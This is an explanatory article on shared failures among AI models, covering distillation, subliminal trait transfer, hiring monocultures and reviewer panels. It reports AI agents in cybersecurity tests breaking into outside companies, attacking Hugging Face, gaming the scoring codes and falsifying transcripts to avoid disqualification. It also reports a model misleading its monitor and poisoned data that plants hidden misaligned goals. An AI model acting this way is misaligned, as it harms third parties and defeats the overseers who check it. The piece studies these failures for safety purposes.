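China's foreign ministry had already called similar claims by the US government "groundless" in April. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote the ministry in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. They also quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Chinese companies had relied on lawful data. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article appeared. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate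 and says that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling its models without permission.

If the allegations are true, four competing developers have all trained models on Claude's answers. Their models wouldn't necessarily resemble Claude in every respect. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so they might write code as Claude does but answer dangerous requests that Claude refuses.

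### Working like the teacher

One study compares a student with a teacher from another company. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) examined how ten coding agents worked on real software problems. A coding agent is a language model that works in steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work.

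Oderinwale measured how far apart two agents' mixes of actions were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average of the two mixes) − average of H(first mix) and H(second mix),

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied a mix is. The result is 0 if the agents use every action equally often and 1 if they have no actions in common.

| Agents compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Claude teacher and Qwen student | 0.25 |
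| Different generations of one model family | 0.52 |
| One model in two different software frameworks | 0.53 |

The teacher and student also had the same most distinctive habit, which was to create a file and then immediately run a test.

This is a single pair. The ten agents didn't include Qwen2.5-32B without the extra training, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance came from Claude. Both agents also ran in the same software framework, which by itself makes agents behave more alike. Similar working habits also don't imply similar bugs. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use in its successful attempts and 19.3% in its failed ones, so working like Claude had little to do with whether it succeeded.

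### A planted mistake

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to make a specific mistake, to test whether teachers cause their students' mistakes. The task was to score eight items, such as shopping results, and return a list of all eight. They fine-tuned each teacher on examples in which about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item, until the teacher left out the eighth item in about 20% of its own answers. Before distillation, the students made this mistake at most once in 808 answers.

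Li and colleagues then trained the students in three ways. The simplest was to fine-tune them on the teacher's answers. In the other two, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher assessed each token (a word or part of a word). The forward method pushes the student towards the token the teacher would have chosen at that point. The reverse method, which some recent post-training recipes use, makes the student's choice more or less likely depending on the probability the teacher assigns to it. The table shows how much the students' error rates rose, in percentage points.

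| Model family | Teacher's error rate | Rise after copying the teacher's answers | Rise with the forward method | Rise with the reverse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3 | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 (smallest student) | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Olmo 3 | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

The reverse method can correct only what the student does, and these students hardly ever stopped early. Let p be the student's probability of making the mistake and q the teacher's. Apart from a factor for the size of the training step, the push on the student's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), is

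- forward: 2(q − p)
- reverse: 2p(1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p).

With q at 20% and p at 0.07%, the forward push is 0.40 and the reverse push is only 0.008. If the student already makes the mistake 5% of the time, the two pushes are much closer, at 0.30 and 0.15. Li and colleagues warn that the formula doesn't accurately predict how fast a student will change, but its general direction fits their results. Qwen3 students that made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of their answers picked it up quickly even with the reverse method. When training lasted five times as long, three of eight students that had started without the mistake also picked it up.

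A company that distils a rival's model through a chat service usually sees only finished answers, so it would have to train its own model on that text. In every model family, students trained this way made the mistake about as often as their teachers. Each student came from the same family as its teacher, but the shortened lists were visible in the text, so a student from another family should be able to learn from them too.

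The usual tests can miss such a mistake. If a model stops early 20% of the time, its most likely answer is still a complete list. Developers would have had to sample several answers to each prompt, rather than check only the most likely one, to find the inherited mistake in the Qwen3 students.

Stopping a list early is also an easy mistake to generalise, because every list requires a decision about when to stop. A wrong birth date for one king gives a student no rule to apply elsewhere. The student might still repeat that date, but these experiments don't show how many isolated factual errors a student would retain.

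### Fewer mistakes, but more of them shared

A student that inherits some of its teacher's mistakes can still be more accurate than it would have been without the teacher. The most detailed evidence comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise which jets (sprays of particles from collisions) came from a top quark. They combined six teachers with five types of student and compared each result with that of the same student trained alone.

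In all 30 combinations, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes. These mistakes were also specific to the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that didn't come from a top quark, a student was more likely to mistake it for a top-quark jet if its own teacher had.

But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. When trained alone, the simplest type of student wrongly accepted one in 393 of these other jets, or about 509 in 200,000. With the strongest teacher, it wrongly accepted one in 604, or about 331 in 200,000. The students also learned from the true answers, which could correct the teacher. A developer training a chatbot on open-ended questions usually has no such answers.

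Two students with different designs made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher, which matters to anyone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two students each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, independently of each other, and a teacher gets 60 wrong. After learning from the teacher, each student still makes 10 mistakes on the 940 questions the teacher got right, and repeats some of the teacher's 60 mistakes.

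| | Each student's mistakes | Questions both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 100 | 10 |
| Each inherits 40 of the teacher's 60 mistakes | 50 | 27 |
| Each inherits 17 of the teacher's 60 mistakes | 27 | 5 |

In the second row, each student makes half as many mistakes as before, but the two are wrong together almost three times as often. In the third row, both individual and joint mistakes become rarer. Distillation increases joint mistakes when each student inherits more than about 24 mistakes. The table assumes that each student inherits a random selection. If some mistakes are easier to copy than others, both students will tend to inherit the same ones, and joint mistakes will start to increase at a lower number.

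Goel and colleagues used small language models to supervise larger ones, and the larger students repeated about 28% of the avoidable failures, which is close to the result in the third row. But companies that copy a rival usually choose a model stronger than their own, and a student less capable than its teacher may be less able to reject a bad answer.

### Subliminal learning

Developers can filter out the faults they notice in a teacher's answers. But in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that some traits pass to the student model even when nothing in the text refers to them.

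Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had this teacher continue lists of numbers, which produced sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining answers without the instruction about owls, and asked it for its favourite animal. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time.

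Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still became misaligned. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, a student gave the reply that Live Science used as its headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

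Numbers are artificial training data, but the effect also appeared with computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In the maths experiment, the filter kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. Students of a misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers didn't, so the misalignment must have come from the teacher. The researchers read many of the examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably revealed the trait.

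A student doesn't always acquire exactly the trait its teacher has. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training a student on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a related one.

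### Why the two models usually have to match

Training on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most other pairs of different models also showed no reliable effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states that the effect occurs when the teacher and student have "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models", the models from which fine-tuning starts.

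Suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is 2a + b, and it writes the number a + b. Training it to prefer owls raises a twice as fast as b, because a has twice the effect on that preference. When a reaches 2 and b reaches 1, its preference for owls is 5 and, as a side effect, the number it writes has changed from 0 to 3.

Training a fresh copy to write 3 raises both parameters to 1.5, because they affect the number equally. The copy's liking for owls is now 4.5, although its training never involved owls. Another company's model might write a − b, and its liking for owls might be a + b. Training that model to write 3 moves a to 1.5 and b to −1.5, so its liking for owls stays at 0.

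Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer.

Experiments on larger models fit this explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction. Fine-tuning a student on the numbers that model then writes shifts the student in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. But models from different families represent the same idea differently. Pushing OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote when it had that trait.

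The effect may also depend on the method of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone, but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also weakened when the test prompts didn't open the same way as the training prompts. After training on prompts that opened with Qwen's standard introduction, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the test prompts had the same opening, compared with 9% before training. Without an introduction, the figure was 13%. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning without low-rank training, the category that includes LoRA. Cloud and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 are harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

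Hidden signals of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain faults shared by models from developers that pre-train their own. For instance, Qwen3-32B should not be able to pass a preference for owls to Olmo 3 through lists of numbers, because the Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3 from its own base model.

However, many smaller developers build on the same free base model, so their models could pass traits to one another. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could publish useful-looking data that plants a hidden goal in any model with the same base. Such a trait could also last through many generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each new copy of a small Qwen model learned only from numbers that the previous copy had written. All three chains of copies still showed a preference for owls after ten generations.

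### Traits that cross between families

Ordinary answers carry more meaning than numbers, and some traits can spread through that meaning from one model family to another. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, describe an earlier experiment in which teacher models with a bias, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed every explicit mention of the bias, but it still passed between families such as Gemma and GPT. Filters did not reliably stop it, even when their designers knew what the bias was.

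Jürß and Liò found a trace of the bias by comparing the average meaning of all the answers in each dataset with that of unbiased answers, then looking for the closest words. For a GPT-4.1 teacher that favoured the UK, these included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". A dataset can sound faintly British even if no single answer mentions Britain, and another company's model can learn that tone without sharing any parameters with the teacher.

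Their best method linked a dataset to its true bias 97% of the time and to any given wrong one 7% of the time. It needed answers from an unbiased version of the same teacher, which a company copying a rival's model would not have. Without those answers, the figures were 57% and 11%. Each dataset came entirely from one biased teacher, so a weaker bias in mixed data would probably be harder to find.

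A teacher can even pass on a trait without writing any of the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with existing preference pairs and gives each one a score:

w = log(odds of the chosen answer with a hidden instruction) − log(odds of the chosen answer without it),

where the odds are the teacher's probability of writing the chosen answer divided by its probability of writing the rejected one. Suppose the teacher is normally twice as likely to write the chosen answer, but six times as likely when told to be sycophantic. Then w is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. Training on pairs picked by this score made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. Here the teacher acts more like a judge, since it decides which comparisons the student sees. But someone chose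 the pairs deliberately, and a developer's normal selection might not favour one trait so consistently.

Removing a word from the training signal isn't enough to stop a student from picking up its teacher's preference for that word, either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a preference for a particular name and stopped the students from learning directly about that name. The students' probability of producing it still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average. Related words carried the preference, and because models tend to relate words in similar ways, the student didn't need the same starting parameters as the teacher. Sycophancy, by contrast, passed mostly through the network's inner layers and depended partly on shared starting parameters. When the words that signal agreement and correction were hidden, the students still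 picked up about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy.

Agents can acquire more serious faults. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers removed the unsafe actions from records of a teacher's behaviour and trained students on the rest. Unsafe behaviour still rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, it was 20 points higher than in a comparison group trained on data in the same format. The results varied widely between training runs, so a developer could find nothing wrong with one student and get a less safe one from the next run.

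*Imprinting* (2026) is closer to ordinary distillation because its teachers give correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. Both teachers began as Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained one to accept risks of harm to people and the other to avoid them, then had both answer the same questions. The first teacher's student accepted such risks, while the second's chose the safer option. A developer who checked the answers only for correctness would have found nothing to remove. Later preference training made the students more careful about harm, but supervised fine-tuning on safety examples made them less careful.

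These experiments show that a teacher can change its student. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers made the teachers' traits strong and consistent enough to measure. Engels and Nanda's study of Gemini is a useful complement because nobody had planted the faults they traced to a teacher. None of these studies measured whether two competing companies' models fail on the same questions because they learned from the same teacher.

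### A natural comparison

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has forbidden its researchers to distil rival models since 2023, according to a report by The Information that Stan cites. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation. If both the report and Anthropic's allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba are accurate, comparing those companies' models with ByteDance's might help to show whether learning from a peer's answers passes on its faults.

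Researchers could take models that each company released before and after the alleged copying, and measure how many of Claude's mistakes each one repeats. Suppose the share rises from 30% to 45% for the accused companies' models and from 30% to 38% for ByteDance's. ByteDance's 8-point rise would be an estimate of the effect of shared web text and better training methods, without direct distillation. The accused companies' additional 7 points could be the effect of learning from Claude. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

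It would have to account for accuracy, because more accurate models tend to share more mistakes, and several smaller Chinese rivals have overtaken ByteDance since the ban. ByteDance's models could also have picked up some of Claude's mistakes from the web, which would hide part of the effect. Separating Claude's influence as a teacher from its influence as a judge would be even harder, because DeepSeek allegedly used it as both.

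## What would shared failures cost, and what reduces them?

Shared failures do the most harm to people who depend on a second opinion, because the second system repeats the first one's mistake. Researchers have measured this in hiring and in commercial recognition software. They know much less about the danger to AI safety, where a misbehaving model could get past every model assigned to monitor it. The most promising remedies add information the models lack, such as a verified answer or data from a new source.

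### Rejected by every employer

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against real job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each picked one of the models at random, used it to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent rankings would exclude only 0.3%, and a single shared model would exclude 75%. Using different models therefore prevents most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still leaves far more than independent rankings would.

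Kim and colleagues point out that some of that 20% may be justified. An applicant with no relevant experience should lose to better candidates at every firm, so 0.3% isn't a sensible target.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and one of several hundred models turned the results into a recommendation. The models turned down 42% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

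Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If rejections had been independent, at a rate of 42% per position, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.02% by the same calculation. One reason for the gap is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so several applications in one year were often scored on the same performance. Another is that 42 of the models served more than one employer.

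For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. But those researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would agree about some of them. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

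The vendor's other models could have recommended the rejected applicants. When the researchers had 495 of the models score a sample of 939 applicants, at least 52 models recommended each person. An applicant would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

### Products that fail the same people

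Different companies' products can also fail together. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets. The systems came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows three examples.

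| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising emotions in faces | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging whether a Yelp review is positive | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. They had no trouble labelling the faces that every system got wrong. Their results date from 2020 to 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT, so training on chatbots' answers is unlikely to have caused the shared failures.

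Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that both others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on a set of Chinese reviews, but none were on reviews that both rivals had also got wrong. A developer that tracks only its own accuracy would count these corrections as a success.

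### When a shared ranking helps applicants

Counting rejections can exaggerate the harm in hiring, because employers still have jobs to fill. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, simulated a market with 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs at 25 firms. Sharing an algorithm changes which applicants end up without a job, but the number stays at 500.

In their theoretical model, applicants whom a shared algorithm rates highly enough get offers from every firm and choose their favourite. With separate evaluations, an applicant may impress only a firm near the bottom of their list. So applicants get jobs they like better, on average, with a shared algorithm. Firms do worse because they all rely on the same imperfect score. When many firms judge independently, and very large errors are rare enough, a strong applicant will almost certainly impress at least one.

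Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 firms. As predicted, applicants who found jobs got firms they preferred when every firm used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who could send many applications. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. That fell to about twice as likely when all firms used one model. Firms did best with the newest model from each of five companies. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this market, since those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

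Hedden and Raghavan agree that monoculture needn't leave more people without jobs. They think a stronger objection is that a shared system's mistakes may never be detected. If the system wrongly ranks someone near the bottom of a recruiter's search results, nobody looks at that person's profile, so the system gets no evidence that the ranking was wrong. A less centralised market gives such people more chances to be noticed, though a shared system could also be designed to try out candidates whose rankings are uncertain.

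This reassurance about jobs doesn't apply to factual answers or safety checks. Jobs are limited, so when one applicant is rejected, another gets the job. But if every assistant misses the same drug interaction, no other patient gets a better answer because of it.

### Why unanimous approval can mislead

Suppose 5% of the changes that a company's AI agent makes to a program contain a dangerous flaw. Three models review each change, and each misses 20% of the flaws but never objects to sound code. If their misses are independent, a change that all three approve has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of being flawed. If they all miss the same flaws, the chance is 1 in 96, but the company still sees three approvals.

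*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, says, "In a monoculture, systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." It recommends treating unanimous agreement about unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. But models also agree when a case is easy. To tell the difference, the company could plant known flaws in the code and count how many get past all three reviewers.

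### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four rival companies broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies and outside investigators attribute the break-ins to causes other than training on peers, although the incidents look like the kind of shared failure that such training might cause.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the largest case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Agents that should have been isolated looked for ways to cheat and found one another through a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attackers seem to have been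 looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it offers little evidence about where the behaviour came from.

Anthropic attributes its four cases partly to a testing company's mistake. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic also faults the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real, which it calls biased reasoning, and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

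Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that the security firm Irregular had apparently misconfigured, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). TechSpot reports that Irregular was also Anthropic's testing partner. Two of the four AI developers, Google and Anthropic, therefore had the same tester, which could explain much of the resemblance between their cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing.

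The incidents were also more spread out in time than the news about them. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January, Google's from May and OpenAI's from July. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed three more and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

A misconfigured test explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

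Anthropic found no single root cause in its training for the biased reasoning, but it did find that Mythos 5 had trained with too few exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 for biased reasoning, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8. Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks taught models to cheat. It deliberately trained one Claude model to cheat, and that model attacked in 38% of runs in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic's eight ordinary models never attacked.

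None of the main causes in these accounts is training on another company's model. The accounts fit better with the view that similar training methods can independently produce the same fault. Behavior also varied widely among one company's models in another of Anthropic's simulations, where the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. To test whether peer training plays any part, researchers would have to run the same simulation on models from several companies and know which teachers and judges each company had used.

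### A monitor that believed the model

The Mythos 5 case also shows how one model can mislead another that is supposed to check it. Anthropic later gave the transcript to a monitoring system based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed everything but the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

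The monitor could therefore recognise the danger, so this wasn't a blind spot in the strict sense. But hiding the reasoning would have failed in another of the four cases, where the monitor caught the model only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Its actions alone raised no alarm. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught the model in both cases.

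Models also sway one another when they exchange answers. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three tasks, such as deciding whether a statement is sarcastic. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, then answered again. The researchers scored how far its answer shifted, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change). Most scores were above 0.5.

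Models that gave consistent answers could still be swayed. Google's Gemma-27B gave the same answer in all ten repeats for about 98% of the statements in the sarcasm test, yet its average shift on that test was 0.89. Small models sometimes swayed much larger ones. Mixing model families didn't reliably help either. Answers from a different family swayed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b less than answers from a copy of itself did, but they swayed Llama-70B more.

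Suppose a model reviewing alone would catch a flaw 90% of the time, and seeing another model's approval lowers that by 50 percentage points, to 40%, even if the two models share no blind spots. The simplest precaution is to collect every verdict before any model sees another's. This also prevents some useful corrections, because the shifts that Laustsen and colleagues measured include cases where the other model was right and its explanation corrected a mistake.

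The agents in OpenAI's tests had no such separation. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% quickly joined in. Peer influence may be only part of the reason, since many of the agents already had the goal of fooling the scoring system.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can catch a fault that one judge misses if another member sees it and that member's vote can affect the outcome. Suppose judges A and B both give the wrong verdict on the same 50 of 1,000 cases and are right about the rest. Judge C is weaker and gets 200 wrong, independently of the other two. If the majority decides, C's vote never changes the result, so the panel makes the same 50 mistakes as A alone. If a person instead reviews every case where the judges disagree, C exposes 40 of the 50 mistakes, but the person has to review 230 cases, including 190 that A and B got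 right.

This may help explain why panels have had mixed results. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models beat single ones but still rewarded the habits that every member scored highly. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the refusals about former capitals.

Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues found that leading rivals' errors can overlap about as much as those of models from one company. A developer could instead measure how much the judges' errors overlap on questions with known answers. Much of the data already exists, because benchmarks give many models the same questions. Kim and colleagues encourage leaderboard operators to track these correlations continuously. They also recommend checking a judge against true answers separately for each model it grades, because its bias varies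 from model to model.

Low overlap isn't valuable in itself, since a judge that guesses at random makes errors unrelated to anyone else's but contributes nothing. Correlations between pairs can also hide questions that every model fails, as Chen showed, so a developer should count those questions directly. Toups and colleagues' results suggest a simple way to measure progress, by counting the cases that a new model gets right and every existing model gets wrong.

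### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could also try to build variety into the models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* is a theoretical paper on whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely fail together. Suppose a single training run has a chance q of producing a model that gets a particular case wrong. If k models each learn from a separate dataset, the chance that all of them get it wrong is q^k, or 0.1% for three models when q is 10%.

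When models share a dataset, whether retraining on it fixes a mistake depends on the cause. If the mistake comes from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, a developer can retrain with different choices, and the new model may get the case right. Every model trained on the dataset will probably repeat a mistake that comes from the data itself.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a qualified group whose records look unlike anyone else's. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. If so, all the models may reject the whole group, however many models the developer trains. With 3,000 people, the chance that the group is missing falls to 5%, and with 7,000 to about 0.1%. The paper proves that in the worst case, this need for more data is unavoidable.

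Retraining on the same data provably helps when the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices it almost always produces the same model, even from a different sample. Since the sample hardly affects the outcome, the random choices must account for most of the differences between models, and new random choices can produce different mistakes.

The theory covers yes-or-no decisions, and training a chatbot is much more complicated. Still, the theory suggests that using one teacher for several models has a drawback that random variation can't remove. If the teacher's answers never show a skill, the models won't learn it from more of those answers. Developers would need another teacher that has the skill, or new examples from people. Splitting the data between several models can also make their errors more independent, but each model then has less to learn from.

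### Answers from outside the group

Verified answers can reveal a mistake that every model makes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, training with a true answer key almost entirely avoided the refusals that strict model judges caused.

A developer can look for shared faults by checking a random sample of the answers that a panel approves. If a fault affects 2% of those answers, checking 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. A fault that affects 0.1% would require about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The checker also has to recognise the fault, which is harder for medical advice than for arithmetic.

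People share blind spots too. Toups and colleagues found that when classifying images of skin conditions, dermatologists were more likely than models to all be right or all be wrong about the same image. But the models agreed with one another more on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin, and the dermatologists did not. Human review therefore helps most where people's mistakes differ from the models', even if the reviewers often agree with one another.

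A model may also learn to satisfy an automatic check without doing the task. In OpenAI's hacking test, agents had to prove they had broken into a target by submitting a secret code stored there. Within hours, they worked out how the test generated the codes and could produce the right one for any task. They held back from using these codes because they expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so some looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. A check of this kind is reliable only if the model can't tamper with the evidence.

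### Disclosing which models took part

Disclosure shows people where to expect failures, though it doesn't prevent them by itself. A hospital that knows which teacher and judge were used to train its assistant can look for a second assistant trained with different ones. Researchers need the same information to measure the effect of a shared judge. The similar behaviour of Anthropic's and Google's models in the break-ins is less puzzling once we know that Irregular ran tests for both companies.

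The pymetrics study was possible only because the vendor gave researchers records of the same applicants across employers. A study of a single employer can't show who gets rejected everywhere. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied what happens when several firms share one.

A useful disclosure for a language model would list its teachers, judges and opponents, and what each one contributed. The Allen Institute for AI already publishes most of this for Olmo 3. Commercial developers have reasons not to, since publishing it would reveal part of their methods and could expose them to accusations of copying a rival without permission. They could instead give the list in confidence to an outside evaluator, which would tell customers only whether two models shared a teacher or judge.

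Even a complete list would leave out models whose answers reached the training data through web text, usually without a label.
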